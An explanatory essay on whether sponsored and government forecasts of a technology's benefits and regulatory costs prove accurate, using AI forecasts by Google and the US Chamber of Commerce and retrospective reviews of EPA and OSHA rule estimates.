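# How accurate are sponsored forecasts of a technology's benefits and costs?

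## Sponsored forecasts and how to check them

A sponsored forecast is an estimate of a technology's value, or of the cost of regulating it, made or funded by a party that stands to gain or lose from the decision it informs. Companies, trade associations, government agencies and campaign groups publish such forecasts, and lawmakers rely on them when deciding what to build, subsidise or restrict.

Sponsored forecasts have put large figures on both the benefits of artificial intelligence and the costs of regulating it. In *Google's Impact* (2023), a report commissioned by Google, the consultancy Public First estimated that generative AI tools (software that produces text, images or code) could create over £400 billion in value for the British economy by 2030. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, calculated that extending Colorado's 2024 AI law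 to the whole United States could cost up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. That law aimed to make firms that use AI in decisions such as hiring or lending assess their systems for discrimination and notify the people affected. Nobody can check either forecast in time to help the lawmakers reading it, but it is possible to check how earlier forecasts with similar sponsors turned out, and whether they missed in one direction regularly enough to correct for.

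### What the numbers refer to

Google sells AI tools, and the Chamber speaks for firms that would have to comply with the rules, so both are clearly sponsors. Governments can be sponsors too, because a government that plans to spread AI has a stake in the forecast, though a less commercial one than Google's. The British government repeated the £400 billion figure in its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, and an opposition MP later asked what evidence supported it. The UK Parliament's written record of the exchange, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, traced the figure to the Google report. He also gave a newer official estimate of £120 billion in 2030, within a range of £55 billion to £140 billion that he called "hugely uncertain". He did not withdraw the older figure, as the journalist Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK AI growth figure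 of £400bn came from a Google report*.

The two British figures also measure different things. Narayan's is gross value added, the value of what an economy produces, for 2030 alone. Public First's is "value", and it leaves out the impact on some jobs and businesses, according to HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report*. That makes it a gross benefit, which counts gains without subtracting losses. Google's *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023) adds that the gains would come "under the right conditions", a qualification Google could point to if they fall short in 2030.

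Both forecasts are ex ante estimates: their makers produced them before the technology or rule took effect. An ex post estimate comes afterwards, from what happened. It is tempting to treat the ex post figure as the truth, but the cost of a rule is a difference between two worlds, one with the rule and one without, and nobody can observe the second. Analysts have to guess at it, and that guess is the baseline. The economists Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, call the choice of baseline "in some degree arbitrary". They give the case of a 1990 American law on sulphur dioxide from power plants. The official forecasters had not foreseen about two million tons of reductions that came from railway deregulation and other causes unconnected with the rule. An analyst who credits those tons to the law gets a different cost per ton from one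 who puts them in the baseline. (The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, part-funded the paper, and Morgenstern was on leave from a post there. So a leading check on the agency's forecasts has a sponsor of its own.)

Direct costs are mostly what regulated parties spend to comply, including equipment, staff time, audits and legal advice, plus what the government spends on enforcement. Indirect costs are knock-on effects such as abandoned investment, delayed innovation and lost jobs. Harrington and colleagues list which of these costs American agencies usually count when they forecast the cost of a rule. The agencies always include capital and operating spending and sometimes include legal costs. They leave out managers' diverted attention, disrupted production, discouraged investment and delayed innovation.

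Nobody knows how much those omissions matter. Harrington and colleagues cite economy-wide models in which the long-run cost to society exceeds direct spending by 30 to 50 percent, but they add that nobody has tested such models against real outcomes, and that perhaps nobody can. Researchers who looked for hidden costs in companies' accounts reached very different estimates. In a study of the steel industry, each dollar of reported spending on pollution control was associated with as much as $12 of total cost. A study of 11 industries found 80 cents, meaning that firms recouped part of the money elsewhere. Benefits are even harder to estimate. Bombardini, Trebbi and Zhang report in *Measuring the Costs and Benefits of Regulation* that most of the recent progress in method concerns private compliance costs, while social costs and benefits of any sort remain much harder to assess.

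Researchers can check almost none of the Chamber's estimate of 713,000 jobs. Crenshaw and Richards took their method from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group that had modelled the law's effect on Colorado alone. Its analysts assumed a 1% rise in production costs across six industries, fed that into a macroeconomic model, and got a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs and nearly $7 billion of output in 2030. The 1% is the direct cost, the only part that anyone could later compare with invoices, and the analysts chose it to show what a minimal burden would do.

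### One forecast, three verdicts

Even when only direct costs are counted, a forecast can be accurate for unit cost but not for total cost, or the reverse. Unit cost is the cost per firm, plant or product, and total cost is the unit cost multiplied by the number affected. Harrington and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented rule. A regulator expects the rule to cover 100 plants, each emitting 100 units of pollution a day, and to cut each plant's emissions to 25 units a day at a cost of $200,000 per plant. After the rule takes effect, a trade association surveys its members about what they actually spent. Here are five things it might find.

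| | Plants | Emissions per plant, before and after | Cost per plant | Total cost | Pollution removed | Cost per unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100 | 100 to 25 | $200,000 | $20m | 7,500 | $2,667 |
| Cheaper compliance | 100 | 100 to 25 | $100,000 | $10m | 7,500 | $1,333 |
| More plants | 150 | 100 to 25 | $200,000 | $30m | 11,250 | $2,667 |
| Cleaner plants beforehand | 100 | 50 to 25 | $200,000 | $20m | 2,500 | $8,000 |
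| Dirtier plants afterwards | 100 | 100 to 50 | $200,000 | $20m | 5,000 | $4,000 |
| Several surprises at once | 200 | 50 to 25 | $100,000 | $20m | 5,000 | $4,000 |

Most people who complain that a forecast was too high mean that compliance turned out cheaper than predicted. The next three outcomes are quantity errors, where the regulator got the cost per plant right but misjudged how many plants there were, how dirty they had been, or how clean they would become. Plants can stay dirtier than planned when enforcement fails, or when a rule prescribes equipment that works less well than expected.

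In the last row, there are twice as many plants as the regulator expected, and each initially polluted half as much and spent half as much as forecast. The cost forecast was therefore too high per plant ($200,000 against an actual $100,000), too low per unit of pollution removed ($2,667 against $4,000), and exactly right in total. An industry lobbyist, an environmental campaigner and the agency's economist could each quote a correct number from that row and still disagree about whether the forecast was accurate.

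Estimates of what AI rules cost can have the same problem. The Common Sense Institute read the definitions in Colorado's AI law so broadly that most employers with a connection to the state would fall under it. A narrower reading would lower the estimated total cost without changing the cost per firm.

### Three ways to keep score

Bias is how far forecasts miss in the same direction on average, while error is the size of the miss in either direction. A forecaster who is always 30% too high has a clear bias and a modest error, and a reader can correct the forecasts by dividing by 1.3. A forecaster who is too high by a factor of two half the time and too low by a factor of two the other half has no bias worth correcting and is much less useful.

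The crudest method is to check whether the outcome falls within a band around the forecast. Harrington and colleagues count a cost forecast as accurate if the later estimate falls within the forecasters' range, or within 25 percent of their figure if they gave only one. They chose this method because the studies they had collected were too different from one another for anything more exact. By this test, the £400 billion forecast would pass with any outcome from £300 billion to £500 billion. The government's forecast came with a range, so it would pass with any outcome from £55 billion to £140 billion. One weakness of the method is that a forecaster who gives a wide enough range can hardly fail. Another is that it gives the same label, "overestimate", to a forecast 50 percent too high and one ten times too high.

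The forecast ratio, which is the forecast divided by the outcome, keeps the size of the error. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high. In the last row of the table, the ratio is 2 per plant, 0.67 per unit of pollution and 1 in total. Transport researchers often publish the inverse, outcome over forecast. An ordinary average of these ratios can suggest bias where there is none. For example, a forecast that is double the outcome scores 2 and one that is half the outcome scores 0.5, and their ordinary average is 1.25. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root gives 1, which correctly shows no bias.

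The forecast ratio is also uninformative when the outcome is close to zero or has the opposite sign from the forecast. EPA expected its 1986 ban on the weedkiller dinoseb to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then let them use a more cost-effective chemical, and they saved around $400,000 a year, which makes the ratio minus 175.

With enough cases, analysts can run a regression of outcomes on forecasts, which means fitting a line through all the pairs:

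outcome = a + b × forecast

In the equation outcome = a + b × forecast, a is 0 and b is 1 if the forecasts are right on average at every size. Since rules and projects differ in size by factors of thousands, it usually makes sense to take logarithms of the outcomes and forecasts first, so that a few very large ones don't determine the result. After taking logarithms, if b is 1, an a of −0.69 means that outcomes are typically half the forecast. A b below 1 means that larger forecasts tend to overshoot by more. The method is useful here because it can include an extra constant, c, for sponsored forecasts, which measures how their outcomes differ from those of independent forecasts of the same size. If c were −0.22, outcomes would be about 20% lower for the sponsored forecasts.

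A low b by itself is no evidence that forecasters shaded their forecasts, because random error pulls b below 1 even without bias. An unusually high forecast is more likely than not to contain an upward error. If random errors spread the forecasts out as much as the real differences between projects do, b is one half even when every forecaster was honest and right on average.

### What sponsors have reason to get wrong

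Harrington and colleagues explain why sponsored forecasts err in one direction by pointing to the shared interests of the agency that funds a project and the contractor who builds it. The two may quarrel over details, but both want a bigger programme and neither wants headlines about its rising cost. Their forecasts should therefore put costs too low and benefits too high. Harrington and colleagues cite Pickrell's 1992 study of rail transit in eight American cities, where local officials "grossly" overestimated ridership and underestimated building and running costs. Pickrell blamed federal subsidies that favoured expensive projects over buses.

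A regulated firm's forecasts of what a rule will cost should come out too high. The firm would rather not have the rule, it knows more than the regulator about its own options, and a high cost figure is its best argument. Disputes over official estimates divide along similar lines. In 1998, the US Office of Management and Budget observed that industry representatives and think tanks mostly accused the government of understating costs, while public interest groups and federal agencies mostly said it overstated them.

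On incentives alone, we should expect both AI forecasts to be too high, because Google promotes the technology and forecasts a benefit, while the Chamber represents regulated firms and forecasts a cost.

There are exceptions, because some firms want the rule. A $1 million audit is 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $1 billion a year and 10% for one that sells $10 million, so a large firm may gain from a requirement that costs it money. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and a firm in that position has reason to understate the rule's cost. Harrington and colleagues suggest the chemical company du Pont as a possible example. It held patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases then common in refrigerators and foam, and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share. The case is weak evidence that such firms understate costs, because the early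 cost estimates for the phase-out came from the research organisation RAND and turned out too high.

The design of the rule can also reverse the incentive. Kwerel argued in 1977 that firms gain by understating their costs when they face a pollution fee and by overstating them when they face tradable permits. A regulator who believes cleanup is cheap will aim for less pollution, and because each additional unit does less harm at that lower level, will set a lower fee. If the regulator believes cleanup is expensive, it will issue more permits.

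### Shading, optimism and selection

A forecast that misses in the sponsor's favour may be dishonest or merely optimistic. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately shading a forecast to win a decision. The usual example is Robert Moses, who built much of New York's public works between the 1920s and the 1960s. According to his biographer Robert Caro, he routinely gave legislators a low price, started building, then returned with a figure several times higher. Optimism bias is an honest tendency to expect lower costs and larger benefits than occur. The French attempt at a Panama canal in the 1880s involved both. Its engineers sincerely underestimated the job because they were thinking of Suez, and when the error became clear, the company's leaders refused to revise the costs because they feared the share price would fall.

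Optimism and deliberate shading both make a promoter's forecast too favorable, so the direction of the error cannot show which caused it. For a regulated firm they push in opposite directions, because optimism lowers its estimate of compliance costs and shading raises it. A firm's high estimate is not necessarily deliberate, however. Harrington and colleagues point out that few firms will pay engineers to find the cheapest way to meet a rule that may never take effect in its present form. Analysts instead quote the price of equipment already on the market, and firms find the savings later, when they have to comply.

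Selective publication can inflate forecasts even when every study is honest and unbiased. Suppose the true gain from a technology is £100 billion, and a sponsor commissions two independent studies, each equally likely to estimate £50 billion or £150 billion. If the sponsor publishes only the larger result, the published figure averages £125 billion. Harrington and colleagues describe the same mechanism within large projects, which they call the "winner's curse". Planners choose the components that look cheapest, which tend to be those with estimates that are too low, so the project overruns even though nobody biased the estimates.

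Selective reporting can happen even when the different estimates are public. The Common Sense Institute estimated 2030 job losses from Colorado's law at 328, 764, 1,480, 30,359 and roughly 40,000, depending on the part of the economy and the assumptions used. Crenshaw and Richards quoted the 40,000 figure.

Selection also affects which forecasts can be checked. Colorado replaced its law with a lighter one in May 2026, weeks before the original was to take effect, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The forecast of 40,000 jobs therefore can't be compared with an outcome. Whether or not that forecast influenced Colorado's decision, a cost forecast that helps to stop a rule also prevents the outcome that would have tested it. A reference class, a group of similar past cases whose outcomes are used to correct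 a new forecast, can include only rules that went ahead. If the forecasts that stop rules tend to be inflated, the remaining record will make forecasters look more accurate than they are.

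## Reviews of official estimates: what regulators predicted and what happened

Government agencies have left the best record for checking cost forecasts, because they have to publish them. Since 1981, a series of executive orders has required American agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before issuing them, and researchers have compared the estimates for a few dozen rules with what firms actually spent. The cost estimates were more often too high than too low, although economists disagree about whether that amounts to bias. Agencies have a reason to underestimate costs, because they want their rules to go through, but if that were the main influence, the estimates would tend to be too low.

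### Eight workplace rules

*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) is an early and unusually detailed check of official estimates. The Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for Congress, produced it because Congress wanted to know how well the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the regulator of workplace hazards, predicted the effects of its rules. The report compares OSHA's forecasts for eight rules, dating from 1974 to 1989, with industry surveys and other evidence from the field.

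| Rule | Forecast cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228 million to $278 million |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Lead in smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million by early 1994 |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $24 million a year | Somewhat more than forecast |
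| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year |
| Grain dust, 1987 | $41 million to $69 million a year | No usable figures |
| Power presses, 1988 | $49 million to $77 million a year, against savings of $182 million | Almost no firm adopted the technology that the rule allowed |
| Maintenance platforms on tall buildings, 1989 | A net saving | A smaller saving, because developers put up fewer towers |

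Five of these rules have a cost figure, or at least a rough judgement, on both sides. Four of the five forecasts were too high: by a factor of nearly two for formaldehyde, more than three for cotton dust and vinyl chloride, and more than seven for lead. (The vinyl chloride forecast came from OSHA's consultant, since the agency published none of its own.)

The reasons for the lower costs differed by industry. Makers of PVC plastic brought in a new process within a year that cut exposure to vinyl chloride and improved production. Textile mills were already replacing old machinery, and the new machines produced less dust. OSHA had assumed foundries would buy ventilation, but they switched to resins containing less formaldehyde. Lead smelters saved money by mostly handing out respirators and protective clothing instead of rebuilding their plants, and lead levels in the air inside were still well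 over the legal limit in 1994.

The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless thought that OSHA had done its main job fairly well. The law required the agency to show that industry could comply, and industry generally could. For that purpose, assuming conventional equipment at a high price is safer than predicting a cheaper alternative that might not survive a court challenge.

### Counting the misses

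Harrington and colleagues looked for every rule that had both an agency forecast and a reasonably detailed later estimate. They consulted more than 50 experts, some of whom were sure that such evidence existed for particular rules, but the researchers could not find it for several of those rules. Their 1999 paper covers 25 rules: ten from EPA, eight from OSHA, four from California and three from abroad. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, underestimated it for 2 and got it about right for 5. The other 6 were impossible to judge. (The paper's abstract says that agencies underestimated the cost of 6 rules, but that is the count for unit costs.) The version published in a journal in 2000 covers 28 rules, and in it the agencies overestimated total cost for 14 and underestimated it for 3.

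*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011), by an EPA economist, summarises several other counts. In 2005 the US Office of Management and Budget examined 47 rules from five agencies and could compare figures for 40. It found that 16 cost forecasts were too high, 12 were too low and 12 were about right. A British review in 2006 found that regulators had overestimated costs for five of eight rules and underestimated them for two. (Simpson gives 15 overestimates for the 2000 paper, but his figures for it add up to 29 rules.)

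Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, applied a stricter standard of evidence and got a much less definite answer. They accepted only peer-reviewed studies, which left 28 studies of 13 EPA rules, and 11 of those studies covered a single programme for trading sulphur dioxide permits. They could judge whether the forecast of total cost was too high, too low or about right for only three rules. EPA had overestimated two and got one about right. Two of the three researchers worked at EPA, but the inconclusive result doesn't obviously favour the agency.

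| Review | Rules | Total cost too high | Too low | About right | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | 25 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11, including unclear | |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | 47 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| British review, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

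Adding these rows together would count some rules more than once. Harrington and colleagues took six of their rules from the workplace review, and the Office of Management and Budget took nine of its rules from Harrington and colleagues, so some rules appear in the literature three or four times. The rules are also not a random sample. Researchers study rules for which data exist, so power stations, which have detailed public records, appear often.

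Resources for the Future, the research institute that published the 1999 paper, later tried to avoid this problem by commissioning new studies. They covered 34 outcomes of 24 rules, and the researchers could compare forecast and actual costs in 12 cases. Ten forecasts were too high, two were too low, and none was within 25 percent. The result is less one-sided than it looks, because four of the ten concern a single programme of loans for sewage works, counted separately in four states.

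EPA (2014) also carried out four case studies of its own rules and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge its forecasts broadly. Its analysts had trouble finding data and separating spending on pollution control from other investments that firms made at the same time.

### Total costs and unit costs

Forecasts of total cost and unit cost have been wrong in different ways. Harrington and colleagues found that, for EPA and OSHA rules, 6 forecasts of unit cost were too high, 6 were too low and 7 were about right. Of the forecasts of how much pollution or exposure the rules would remove nationwide, 9 were too high and only 1 was too low.

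State and foreign agencies overestimated unit costs in six cases out of seven. Agencies that used market incentives, such as tradable permits or charges, instead of direct orders overestimated them in seven of eight cases, and possibly in all eight. A permit market lets each firm find its own cheapest method, which makes the methods harder to predict. Economists also like to study permit markets, and rules that use market incentives made up eight of the 25 in the sample but only a tiny share of all regulation. The sample therefore probably exaggerates how often agencies overestimate costs.

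The distinction between total and unit costs matters because, as Harrington and colleagues note, an error in quantity changes the benefits as well as the costs. If a rule covers half as many plants as expected, it costs half as much and removes half as much pollution, so the cost per unit of pollution removed stays the same.

### Why totals came out too high

In some cases, the problem a rule addressed was smaller than the agency thought. OSHA overestimated workers' exposure to asbestos before its 1972 rule, and the number of textile workers its cotton dust rule would protect. EPA similarly overestimated the problem behind its 2004 rule on toxic fumes from car paint. According to Fraas and colleagues, manufacturers were already developing cleaner paints when EPA wrote the rule, and some of the plants it expected to regulate closed for unrelated reasons.

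Spending under OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens fell far below the forecast, mostly because firms didn't fully comply. But OSHA had underestimated the unit cost of controlling the fumes. Harrington and colleagues point out that a rule can cost less in total when each improvement costs more than expected, because the expense pushes firms towards cheaper responses that don't work as well.

Agencies also soften rules after estimating their cost. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 rules, all of which were changed during drafting to reduce costs. Some changes come days before publication, and the agency's economists may not be involved. If nobody updates the estimate, it applies to a stricter rule than the one firms must obey. Harrington and colleagues call the evidence for this anecdotal but fairly strong.

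In all three situations the public gets less protection than the agency promised. Innovation, by contrast, lowers the cost without reducing the benefit. Forecasters expected scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power station smoke, to catch 80 to 85 percent of the gas and to work about 85 percent of the time. Both figures turned out to be around 95 percent. They also thought older boilers could burn only 5 percent low-sulphur coal in a blend, but operators managed 40 percent. In the most extreme case in the paper, officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers found ways to adapt and destroyed three.

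The forecasts may still have been right when officials made them. Harrington and colleagues note that industry protests can delay a rule for years, and that firms use the time to find cheaper methods. If the government had imposed the rule at once, the cost might have been close to the original estimate. In the two years that American officials spent on the phase-out of CFCs, companies worked hard to find substitutes, including a refrigerant that had no commercial production method when the first forecasts appeared.

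Regulators' forecasts for new technology can also be too optimistic. EPA expected large volumes of ethanol from grasses and farm waste to help fuel suppliers meet its 2010 rule on renewable fuels. Fraas and colleagues report that the fuel never reached commercial scale. EPA had also assumed that petrol would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022, but the two prices stayed close together. It had forecast substantial savings, but instead had to revise the mandated volumes.

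Some official cost estimates are meant to be upper bounds. The EPA division that limits industrial water pollution told Harrington and colleagues that it tries to provide one. Many American rules also require the agency to identify a technology that can meet the standard, and the agency bases its estimate on that technology. Firms can use anything that works, so they will buy the identified technology only if it is the cheapest option. Corrections also bias estimates upward, because firms complain when an estimate is much too low and the agency fixes it, but no one has the same incentive to complain when it is much too high. Harrington and colleagues think an error in OSHA's formaldehyde analysis survived for this reason.

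They had too few cases to say which of these explanations matters most. They were more confident in rejecting the idea that agencies systematically understate costs to expand regulation, at least for EPA and OSHA. An agency may gain from a low estimate, but it also has reasons to prefer a high one, mainly to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

### The mercury rule

Several of these causes affected EPA's forecast of what its limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power stations would cost. In 2011 EPA put the cost of compliance at $9.6 billion a year. It based this on a computer model of the electricity market that included the latest pollution controls, which it ran five years before plants had to comply in full, as EPA (2021) explained in a reassessment.

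Complying with the EPA air regulation cost much less than forecast. E&E News' *EPA air reg's price tag* (2021) reports that a consultant put the actual cost at about $2 billion a year by 2015, and that electricity trade groups in 2019 estimated their cumulative spending at more than $18 billion. According to Legal Planet's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs*, the trade groups' estimate is slightly higher per year than the consultant's, and another expert's estimate is about one-eighth of the forecast. These estimates imply that the forecast was between four and eight times the actual cost. EPA now believes its forecast was billions of dollars too high.

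Part of the error was in the baseline. American natural gas production grew by around 50% between 2011 and 2015 as fracking spread, and cheap gas displaced a lot of coal. Coal plants that closed because they couldn't compete with gas didn't need new filters. Many plants that stayed open also complied without the expensive equipment in EPA's model.

Legal Planet suggests that nobody may ever know the rule's real cost, because it is so hard to tell whether plants closed because of the rule or because of gas prices. If the rule did close some of them, a tally of equipment spending would miss part of its cost.

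EPA used the same $9.6 billion figure in 2011, when it was promoting the rule, and in 2020, when it was attacking the rule's legal basis under the Trump administration. A memo by EPA (2020) restated the original forecast and offered no new estimate of what plants had spent, although much lower figures had been public for years, according to E&E News. In an unsigned statement, EPA defended using the figure by saying that even a lower cost probably far exceeded the benefits, which it put at $6 million at most.

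The next administration reversed the decision, and EPA (2023) cited a reassessment of actual costs among its reasons. EPA then tightened the limits in 2024. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) describes the agency's return to the 2012 standards in February 2026. It's hard to assign a fixed interest to a sponsor whose position changes with each election. If an agency makes an estimate cautiously high to defend a rule, that estimate can later become the best argument against the rule.

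### Simpson's objection

Simpson argues that a forecaster with no bias at all could produce a record like this one. He has two reasons, both statistical.

Counts of forecasts that were too high or too low can mislead, because an unbiased forecast of total cost may be too high more often than too low. Total cost is the product of two uncertain numbers, the cost per plant and the number of plants, and the distribution of such a product tends to be lopsided. Suppose a filter will cost either $100,000 or $300,000, and either 50 or 150 plants will need one, with every combination equally likely. The four possible totals are $5 million, $15 million, $15 million and $45 million, so the unbiased forecast is their average, $20 million. That forecast will be too high three times out of four, but it is right on average because it is far too low the rest of the time.

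In Simpson's example, both quantities are equally likely to take any value between zero and a maximum, and roughly 60 percent of outcomes fall below the average. Innovation could have the same effect if firms usually find a cheap solution but occasionally face a very expensive problem.

His other argument is that averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can make unbiased forecasts look too high. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, so the unbiased forecast is 100. The ratio is 2 if the rule costs 50 and 2/3 if it costs 150, and the average is 1 1/3. An economist who averaged the ratios for many such rules would wrongly conclude that regulators overestimate costs by a third. Using the geometric mean reduces the error but doesn't remove it, since it gives about 1.15.

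Simpson therefore prefers a regression of outcomes on forecasts, in which unbiased forecasts should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. He found only 18 rules with usable totals for both the forecast and the outcome: six American, one Canadian, three British and eight Dutch. Only 7 of the 28 rules in Harrington and colleagues' paper qualified, and one of those was from EPA. The fitted slope was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and the intercept was not statistically distinguishable from 0. He could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

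Individual forecasts were still poor. The ratio of forecast to actual cost ranged from 0.207, for a British food hygiene rule that cost about five times its forecast, to 11.2, for OSHA's lead rule. Simpson concludes that the estimates may be inaccurate more than biased.

His warning about counts and average ratios is right, but the regression supports the forecasters less than it seems to. He ran it on untransformed dollar amounts, so the biggest programmes dominate. The largest, the Dutch waste management programme, came in 12 percent over its $4.8 billion forecast. Without it, the slope of the line through the other 17 falls to about 0.71, more than three standard errors below 1. This doesn't prove bias, because random errors in the forecasts also lower the slope, but it shows that the regression's support for the forecasters depends on one programme. The line is also useless for small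 rules, since it predicts a negative cost for the five cheapest.

The geometric mean of the ratios in Simpson's table, an average in which a doubling and a halving cancel out, puts the typical forecast at 1.27 times the outcome. Because the 18 cases vary so much, the 95 percent range runs from about 0.8 to about 2. The sample is therefore consistent with typical forecasts anywhere from a fifth too low to double the outcome. It is enough to rule out a general tendency to overstate costs fivefold, and it shows that misses by a factor of two or more are common. It is not enough to determine whether readers should reduce an official estimate by 20 percent.

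The five OSHA rules in the sample have a typical ratio of about 3, and the other 13 have one of about 0.9. All the overestimation therefore comes from one agency, whose forecasts had to show that firms could comply with ordinary equipment. The Dutch forecasts are perhaps the fairest test, because they cover eight parts of one national environmental plan, including a category for "other" measures, rather than rules chosen because they interested someone. Forecasts for individual programmes were off by up to a factor of two, and the total was 13 percent too high.

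The 2000 paper counted 14 overestimates among 17 misses. If misses were equally likely in either direction, a count at least that high would happen less than 1 percent of the time. If lopsided costs raised the chance of an overestimate to 60 percent, it would happen about 5 percent of the time. So Simpson's explanation could account for the result, but only with some luck or with costs lopsided enough to raise that chance well above 60 percent. It also implies that the rare underestimates should be large, but both underestimates in the 1999 sample concerned comparatively small rules. The renewable fuel rule is the kind of unexpectedly expensive rule Simpson has in mind, but one case doesn't show how often they occur.

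### Predicted benefits

Fewer researchers have checked the benefits that agencies predicted. The project at Resources for the Future compared predicted and actual benefits or effectiveness in 22 cases. Ten predictions were too high, six were too low and six were about right.

Reductions in workplace deaths are one of the easier benefits to check because those deaths are counted. In *Assessing the Accuracy of OSHA's Projections of the Benefits of New Safety Standards*, Seong and Mendeloff (2004) examined six OSHA safety standards from the 1990s. OSHA had projected that together they would prevent about 500 deaths a year at first, and more later. Seong and Mendeloff tracked the relevant deaths in three national data sources.

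| Standard and year it took effect | Deaths a year before, according to OSHA | Deaths a year that OSHA expected to prevent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical work, 1990 | 235 | 97 | The true starting point was probably nearer 135, and deaths barely fell until 1995 |
| Chemical releases and explosions, 1992 | 330 | 132, then 264 after five years | Deaths from fires and explosions roughly halved in 1992, then stopped falling |
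| Confined spaces, 1993 | 63 | 54 | Deaths fell from 38 in 1992 to 12 in 1999 |
| Electric power, 1994 | 85.5 | About 60 | No lasting fall until after 1997, and then from 44 deaths to 29 |
| Logging, 1995 | 158 | 111 | No sizeable fall |
| Scaffolds, 1996 | 79 | 47 | Four fewer fatal falls in 2000 than in 1996 |

All six projections were too high. Some of the drops in the last column may not be due to the standards, because workplace deaths had been declining for decades. For confined spaces, Seong and Mendeloff compared 44 states with six that already had their own rules, where the federal standard should have changed less. Deaths fell at least as much in those six states. In logging, the death rate also dropped more in the states where OSHA expected less effect.

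Seong and Mendeloff left out standards that OSHA expected to have small effects, because any change would be hard to detect. They acknowledge that this made them less likely to find underestimates. Even so, the size of some errors is difficult to explain by this selection.

Seong and Mendeloff separate each projection into two parts: the number of deaths before the standard, and the share that the standard would prevent. Estimates of the number of deaths improved after 1992, when the government began a proper census of deaths at work. OSHA overestimated the share prevented every time. For electrical work, the agency arrived at a 41 percent reduction by multiplying four percentages: the share of injuries that the standard covered (89), the share due to work practices (75), the share of exposed workers who would receive training (73) and the share not caused by human error (85). Seong and Mendeloff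 found the last step hard to follow, since the standard mainly required training, which would presumably work by reducing human error.

OSHA staff replied that their figures were estimates of what would happen if every employer complied in full, not predictions. Such estimates can reasonably be compared with costs, as long as the costs also assume full compliance. Seong and Mendeloff partly accept this, but they object that OSHA also seemed to assume that trained workers would stop doing dangerous things, which employers' compliance cannot guarantee.

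A reader who lowers an official cost forecast because regulators tend to overestimate costs should consider lowering the benefit forecast too, depending on why the cost was overestimated. For the vinyl chloride rule, firms spent about a quarter of the forecast cost, but Harrington and colleagues judged the predicted reduction in exposure to be accurate, so only the cost forecast needed lowering. For the cotton dust rule, OSHA overestimated both the cost and the number of workers it would protect. The benefit was still large. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the share of textile workers with crippling lung disease fell from 20 percent to about 1 percent.

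## Industry's predictions of what rules would cost

Firms that must obey a rule have more reason than its regulator to overestimate the cost, so several researchers have compared industry's and the regulator's forecasts for the same rule. This is a fairer test than checking industry's forecast alone, because a recession or a cheap new substitute affects the accuracy of both.

### Two forecasts of the same rule

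The consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett made the earliest comparison of this kind for EPA in 1980. According to Simpson, the firm compared industry's and EPA's forecasts for five pollution rules from the 1970s with what companies invested to meet them between 1974 and 1977. Industry had overestimated the investment for four of the rules, and EPA for three. A sixth comparison, of how much environmental rules would add to the price of a new car, was inconclusive.

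EPA's forecasts in that study ranged from 26 percent below reported spending to 156 percent above it, and Harrington and colleagues note that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. They also doubt the spending figures, some of which came from a Census Bureau survey that didn't separate spending by rule. With such uncertain data, four misses against three is weak evidence that either EPA or industry forecast more accurately.

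A later and larger study, *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (Anderson and Sherwood, 2002), covered six American rules on fuel quality and eleven on vehicle emissions. All the forecasters tended to predict larger price increases than followed, and EPA's forecasts were the closest. For the fuel rules, industry's forecasts were from nearly two to six times the actual increase, according to a review for the European Commission, *Ex-post estimates of costs to business of EU environmental legislation* (Oosterhuis, Monier and colleagues, 2006).

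Price increases can understate what a rule costs, however. If competition stops a refiner from charging more, the refiner pays for the new equipment out of profits and the price barely rises. The more often that happened, the closer industry's forecasts were to the true cost.

The gap was much bigger for California's rule on low-emission cars. In 1994 the state's air regulator forecast that the technology would add $114 to the cost of a car, and industry forecast $788. The regulator's 1998 survey found an actual cost of $83, so industry's forecast was more than nine times the outcome and the regulator's was about 1.4 times. But the regulator was checking its own forecast, and the two sides were probably counting different costs. Harrington and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between rival estimates for this rule to whether they included indirect costs.

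Industry's forecast is sometimes the better one. The US General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, reported in *Motor Vehicle Regulations* that carmakers' cost estimates are usually higher than the agencies'. One of its examples is the extra brake light required in the rear window of American cars. The road safety regulator forecast a cost of at most $7.07 a car, and industry forecast up to $17. Harrington and colleagues mention in a footnote that the rule cost about twice the official forecast, so industry was probably closer.

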